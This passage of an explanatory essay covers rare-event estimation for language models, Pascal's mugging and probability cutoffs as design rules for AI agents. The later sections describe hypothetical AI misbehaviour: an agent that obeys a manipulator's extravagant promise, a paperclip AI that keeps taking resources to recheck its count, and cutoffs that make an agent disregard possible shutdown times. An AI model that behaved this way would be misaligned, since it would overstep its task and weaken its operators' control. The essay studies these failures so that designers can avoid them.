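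Running the new method again doesn't make it much more accurate. In repeated tests that deliberately included some of its worst cases, its estimates for a given token hardly changed between runs, but its errors varied widely between tokens. The standard deviation of these errors was a factor of about 5 in the best setting and over 1,000 in the worst. The method is also slow, taking nearly seven minutes per target on the two-layer model, compared with about a second for recombining activations.

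Parulekar and Liu trace the worst errors to the assumed distribution of activations. They tested the method under different assumptions on 12 targets, using inputs made of random hexadecimal characters. With the usual Student-t distribution, 8% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 92% with a normal distribution.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 10^-9 is expected to occur about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest occurrences, their method no longer clearly led overall at α = 1.5, although it still did better on most of the rarer remaining targets.

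### Commercial models

Nobody can run a commercial model four billion times for an experiment, and its users cannot see its activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts multilevel splitting to use only prompts and responses. The method turns each random list of 200 numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a small open model's representation of its vocabulary. It then keeps the 10% of prompts that produce the most extreme responses, varies those and repeats.

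They measured how often models respond with far too much text or repeat themselves endlessly. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, they estimated a 1.3% chance that a prompt would produce at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting, the estimate was 3.4 × 10^-4, the product of three levels at 10% each and a last one at about 34%. This took 3,700 responses, among which ordinary sampling would have produced about one such response, so the gain at this level of rarity is useful but not enormous.

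The estimates depend heavily on how the prompts are made. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an overlong response was 55% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in everyday use. Their method agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases they checked, but they don't claim it is accurate for much smaller probabilities.

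Other researchers use ordinary prompts. According to Parulekar and Liu, Erik Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query in a set is to produce a harmful response, then use the statistics of extreme values to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce one. Rico Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues search complete responses for rare ones.

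### From 10^-9 to 10^-100

The rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's experiments with small models had a probability of about 10^-9. A guardrail that has to keep risks below 10^-12 needs estimates of probabilities a thousand times smaller. Measuring a probability of 10^-20 as precisely as Wu and Hilton measured 10^-9 would take about 4 × 10^20 runs, a hundred billion times as many. Measuring 10^-100 would take about 4 × 10^100 runs.

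Multilevel splitting could produce an estimate for a probability of 10^-20 or 10^-100. If the chance of passing each level is 40%, the first takes about 50 levels and the second about 250, which a computer could manage for a small model. But nobody could check the result by direct sampling, and it would depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution. The chance of a value more than 21.3 units above the centre is about 10^-100 under a standard bell curve, but about 2 × 10^-6 under a Student-t distribution of the kind Parulekar and Liu use.

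## Ignoring small probabilities on purpose

If nobody can check an estimate of 10^-100, an agent might do better to ignore it. Some philosophers defend ignoring tiny probabilities even if the estimates are perfect, because anyone who promises a large enough reward can manipulate an agent that takes every tiny probability seriously.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s that many layers high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again. The threat has a short description, so an AI that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length can't give it a probability nearly small enough to offset the number of victims. One commenter objected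 that paying might just as easily cause the deaths, so the two possibilities should cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny imbalance of this kind is enough to make paying the choice with the higher expected value.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses a promise and smaller numbers. A mugger promises to repay Pascal for handing over his wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to him. At first Pascal resists by trusting the mugger less as the promised repayment grows. The mugger then claims magic powers that can deliver any reward. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

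If an AI thinks it is extremely unlikely to be in a simulation, an offer that depends on its being in one works much like Pascal's mugging. A change that stops an AI from giving in to the mugging may therefore also make it ignore such offers.

### Every theory has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory that avoids such problems has others. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of giving 10^50,000 years.

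In a series of lottery tickets that starts with a guaranteed prize, each ticket can offer a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize than the one before. A theory is "reckless" if it recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. It is "timid" if it rejects one of the trades from ticket to ticket, however much the prize grows. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that "better than" is transitive.

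A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite reward to any modest reward for certain. An infinite reward would be even better, so the agent prefers any chance of one, however small, to any finite reward for certain.

Timidity makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. Suppose one project would create a trillion times as many good lives as another and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a timid theory, the first project is sometimes not better, because of people who may exist in another galaxy whichever project goes ahead.

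### The cutoff rule

Ignoring small probabilities is a form of timidity. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a simple version. The agent has a cutoff ε. For each action a, it drops every outcome less likely than ε and rescales the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. The value of a is then

V(a) = [sum of P(o given a) × u(o)] / [sum of P(o given a)],

where both sums cover only outcomes o with P(o given a) ≥ ε.

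Ignoring a small probability on purpose differs from rounding it to zero inside the model. The agent still stores the probability and can raise it when evidence arrives, and ignores it only when choosing.

The suggested cutoffs vary enormously. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000. A 56-year-old man had roughly that chance of dying within a day, and healthy men of that age ignored it. The mathematician Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16. The probability assigned to Bostrom's mugger, 10^-16, is just below Monton's cutoff, but a mugger who seemed five times as credible would reach it and could then succeed by promising enough.

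Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends cutoffs, arguing that rationality does not require considering outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Smith starts from the rule that agents should ignore outcomes of probability zero. He argues that nobody can follow a rule about an exact number with infinite precision, so there must be some tolerance around zero, which may differ from one decision to the next.

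The encyclopedia's objection is that this argument only permits an agent to ignore small probabilities, so an agent that pays the mugger is still not irrational. This objection matters less for AI design, because a developer choosing between two rational ways to build an agent can pick the one that doesn't pay the mugger.

### Splitting risks and adding them up

The simple rule's result depends on how the agent describes the possible outcomes. Suppose an action has a 10^-8 chance of causing a loss of 10^12 units, and the cutoff is 10^-9. The expected loss is 10,000 units. If the agent's model distinguishes 1,000 equally likely ways for the disaster to happen, each has a probability of 10^-11, which is below the cutoff, so the agent ignores the entire risk. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10^-68, so an agent that considered each order separately would ignore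 them all and have no probabilities left to rescale.

One remedy is to group outcomes that have the same utility and treat them as one, but small differences in the damage would separate them again. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better remedy, called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a total probability of ε at each end. The 1,000 disasters now count, because the chance of an outcome at least that bad is 10^-8. But close to the cutoff, probability matters infinitely more than value, so a chance just below ε of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above ε of creating one.

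Risks that an agent ignores one at a time can add up, like the risks that a guardrail allows. If an AI takes an independent 10^-10 risk of disaster 10^10 times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If the AI ignores probabilities below 10^-9, it ignores the danger every time. The encyclopedia reports a related proof by Yoaav Isaacs that Smith's rule, combined with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes makes an agent take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

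The AI could apply the cutoff to its whole plan, which has a 63% risk, instead of to each action. This doesn't help if 10^10 separate AIs each act once. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid that many defence systems could try to hit. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably stop it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance and saves the small cost of firing, the asteroid hits the Earth.

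The operators could ask whether the group as a whole has a good chance, but then what each should do depends on how many others there are, even if those others are far away and unaffected. Kosonen considers this a drawback. It seems acceptable for copies of one AI, since the developer is in effect choosing for all of them. The developer could also lower the cutoff, but for this many actions it would have to be a probability too small for learned models to estimate reliably.

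### Paying twice for the same ticket

*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that agents that ignore probabilities below a cutoff can lose money through a series of trades. These agents violate Independence, the principle that a preference between two prospects should not change when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions.

Suppose an agent ignores any probability below 10^-9. Ticket X has a 10^-8 chance of paying 10^12 units, so the agent values it at 10,000 units and prefers it to a guaranteed 5,000. Now suppose the agent has a free entry in a draw with a 1% chance of winning ticket X. Its overall chance of the big payment is 10^-10, which it ignores, so it values the entry at nothing. It will therefore pay 1 unit to change the prize to 5,000 units, because a 1% chance of 5,000 is worth 50. If it wins, it pays another unit to swap the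 5,000 for ticket X, and so has paid 2 units for a ticket it could have had free. If it loses, it has wasted 1 unit.

An agent could avoid the loss by making a plan in advance and sticking to it. It would then have to keep the 5,000 units after winning, although by its own rule it would now prefer the ticket.

More complicated cutoff rules also have problems. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore either gives verdicts as reckless as those it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences. Smith lets the cutoff vary with context, but this does not avoid the dilemma.

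Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls "fanaticism", with an argument about ancient India. Someone who rejects long shots may have to reject one even though she knows she would accept it whatever she learned about how well people lived in the Indus Valley thousands of years ago. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument and the one about distant galaxies. Both arguments, unlike the money pump, assume that facts an agent can't affect shouldn't change its choice. Kosonen, drawing on Russell, notes that a general form of this assumption conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Every theory must therefore give up one of the two, which weakens the case against timidity but doesn't remove it.

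### Limiting the stakes instead

A mugging depends on an enormous prize as well as a small probability, so a designer could limit how much any prize is worth to the agent. If Pascal's utility could never rise by more than the value of a million happy days, a 10^-16 chance of any reward would be worth at most 10^-10 happy days, and he would keep his wallet. The usual axioms of expected utility theory also imply that utility has a limit. To resist Yudkowsky's version, an agent also needs a limit on how bad it can consider an outcome. Beckstead and Thomas find that harder to accept, because each extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less than the one before.

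An upper limit on value has odd effects even at ordinary probabilities. Suppose a fair coin flip gives a person 10^10 years of happy life on heads, which is already very close to the limit, and an hour of misery on tails. The person can raise the prize for heads to 10^80 years by accepting one extra second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under a theory with this limit, it may be better to refuse the trade.

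Bounded utility also favors some long shots. In another example, people in a utopia have good evidence that their history was happy, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was happy, the world is already near its maximum value and further improvements add little. The theory may therefore rank an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real above one that helps everyone alive if it isn't.

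A third approach changes the probabilities. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, which would make 3^^^^3 simulated people extremely improbable. But this would also favour the hypothesis that distant galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would take much less computation. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" instead. In its simplest form, it limits the prior probability that one person controls the fate of N others to at most about 1/N. The expected number of lives at stake is then at most about one, however large a number the mugger names.

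Yudkowsky objected that the penalty may suppress such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take seriously. For example, an engineer who really could affect 10^30 future people would have to start by giving that hypothesis a probability of 10^-30. Reaching about even odds would then take 15 independent pieces of evidence, each a hundred times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For 3^^^^3 people, nobody could gather enough evidence in the lifetime of the universe. The penalty works almost like a cutoff in such cases, but it doesn't apply to improbable events that involve no special power over others, such as a fluke in a wire. In this form it doesn't stop Bostrom's mugger either, because he promises the happy days to Pascal himself.

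### A cutoff as a design rule for AI

In the engineering preprint *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes building a probability cutoff into AI agents so that nobody can control them with extravagant promises. An agent would ignore any outcome less likely than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning, such as a hardware fault, corrupted software or a successful deception. If engineers put the chance of such a failure at 10^-10, the cutoff could be no lower than that. Razdan also recommends bounded utility where possible and a prior probability that an offer is deceptive, which the agent would update with experience.

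Linking the cutoff to the agent's reliability is less arbitrary than using the death rate of 56-year-old men. Razdan argues that evidence can never make a hypothesis below the cutoff more credible than a reasoning failure, because a failure could explain the same evidence. This holds for the mugger, since a liar would say just what an honest magician would say, but it does not hold in general. Suppose a lottery draws one of a trillion numbers, each with a prior probability of 10^-12, and the agent reads which one won. A malfunction could have made the agent misread the result, but if it was equally likely to produce any number, the chance of a malfunction that produced this one is only 10^-10 × 10^-12 = 10^-22, so the agent should believe the report by ten billion to one.

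A hypothesis can also affect a decision even if it is less likely than a malfunction. If a malfunction would ruin every action equally, it doesn't change how the agent ranks them, so the less likely hypothesis can still determine which action is best.

The cutoff also doesn't block every mugger. In Razdan's model of the attack, the agent's trust in the promise stays fixed while the promised reward grows. If the agent trusts a promise with probability 10^-9 and would lose 1,000 units by obeying, a promise of 10^13 units has an expected value of 10,000, so the agent obeys. The optional limit on utility could block this attack, so it should be required.

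Razdan suggests that a committee of independent agents could safely use a lower cutoff, because a majority would rarely fail together. But copies of one neural network would not be independent, and a prompt that deceived one would probably deceive the rest. Razdan also considers the objection that a cutoff could hide a grave risk, such as a nuclear meltdown, and answers that most such risks are well above the cutoff and that separate safety analyses can use other thresholds. This is sensible, but it implies that one cutoff should not govern every decision. Razdan reports no tests of the rule and leaves simulations with deceptive opponents to future work.

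### The agent that never stops checking

A cutoff might be more useful against a problem that involves no mugger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses an AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. Even with such a limited goal, the AI may keep taking resources from the rest of the world to check its count. A reasonable agent never gives zero probability to having miscounted, as the principle of regularity also requires, so it can always improve its expected result by checking again.

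Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and nothing else matters to the agent. After the first count, it estimates a 10^-6 chance of failure, and each recount that finds no mistake divides that chance by ten. The first recount has an expected value of about 9 × 10^-7 and the next about 9 × 10^-8. The value never reaches zero, and recounting uses up nothing the agent cares about. With a cutoff of 10^-9, the agent ignores the chance of failure after four recounts, when that chance is 10^-10. Further recounts then have no value, and the agent stops if its designers have told it to do nothing when options tie.

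This works only if the agent's doubt can fall below the cutoff. If the agent always thinks there is a 10^-7 chance that its sensors or memory are faulty, and the cutoff is lower than that, it will keep building new equipment to check them. The cutoff must therefore be above the agent's doubt about its own reliability. This requirement is close to Razdan's rule, which may suit this problem better than the one it was written for.

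The same cutoff disables some of the safety mechanisms. An agent that receives a fixed reward except in a 10^-100 event would ignore the only case in which its actions matter, so it would rank them all equally. A counterfactual oracle with an erasure probability of 10^-10 would have no reason to be accurate. A cutoff would also remove very unlikely shutdown times, which Thornley's agents need to treat as possible. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly criticizes excluding unlikely states because an agent will refuse any bet on a state it has excluded.

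Kosonen discusses versions in which the ignored outcomes can still break ties, as do Beckstead and Thomas. Such a version makes the 10^-100 mechanism work again, because the actions it is meant to decide between tie in every other case. But once the agent's doubt falls below the cutoff, stopping and recounting also tie. The remaining doubt then breaks the tie in favor of recounting, so the agent goes back to checking. The table assumes a cutoff of 10^-9.

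| Behaviour | Plain cutoff | Cutoff with tie-breaking | Bounded utility | Leverage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Bostrom's mugger | No | No | No, if the limit is low enough | Yes |
| Keeps recounting paperclips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts on a reward that depends only on a 10^-100 event | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays 50 units to remove a 10^-10 chance of losing 10^12 | No | No | Depends on the limit | Depends on what the loss involves |

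None of these rules stops the recounting while preserving the 10^-100 mechanism. Penalizing the agent 10^-8 units for each recount would make it stop without a cutoff, because once its doubt falls to 10^-8, another recount is worth only 9 × 10^-9 units. But if the agent's other actions carry similar penalties, those penalties will outweigh any difference that depends on a 10^-100 event.

A designer therefore has to decide which unlikely events the agent should ignore. The program could first suppose that the shutdown signal has been lost, then drop any outcome whose probability, given that loss, is below 10^-9. It would still consider the operators' 30% chance of noticing the failure, but would ignore the chance that a mugger will keep his promise. For the paperclip count, the program would apply the cutoff without first supposing that the count was wrong. An engineer can write these steps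 into a program that calculates expected utilities explicitly, but if a neural network has merely learned to ignore unlikely events, nobody has chosen which ones it ignores.
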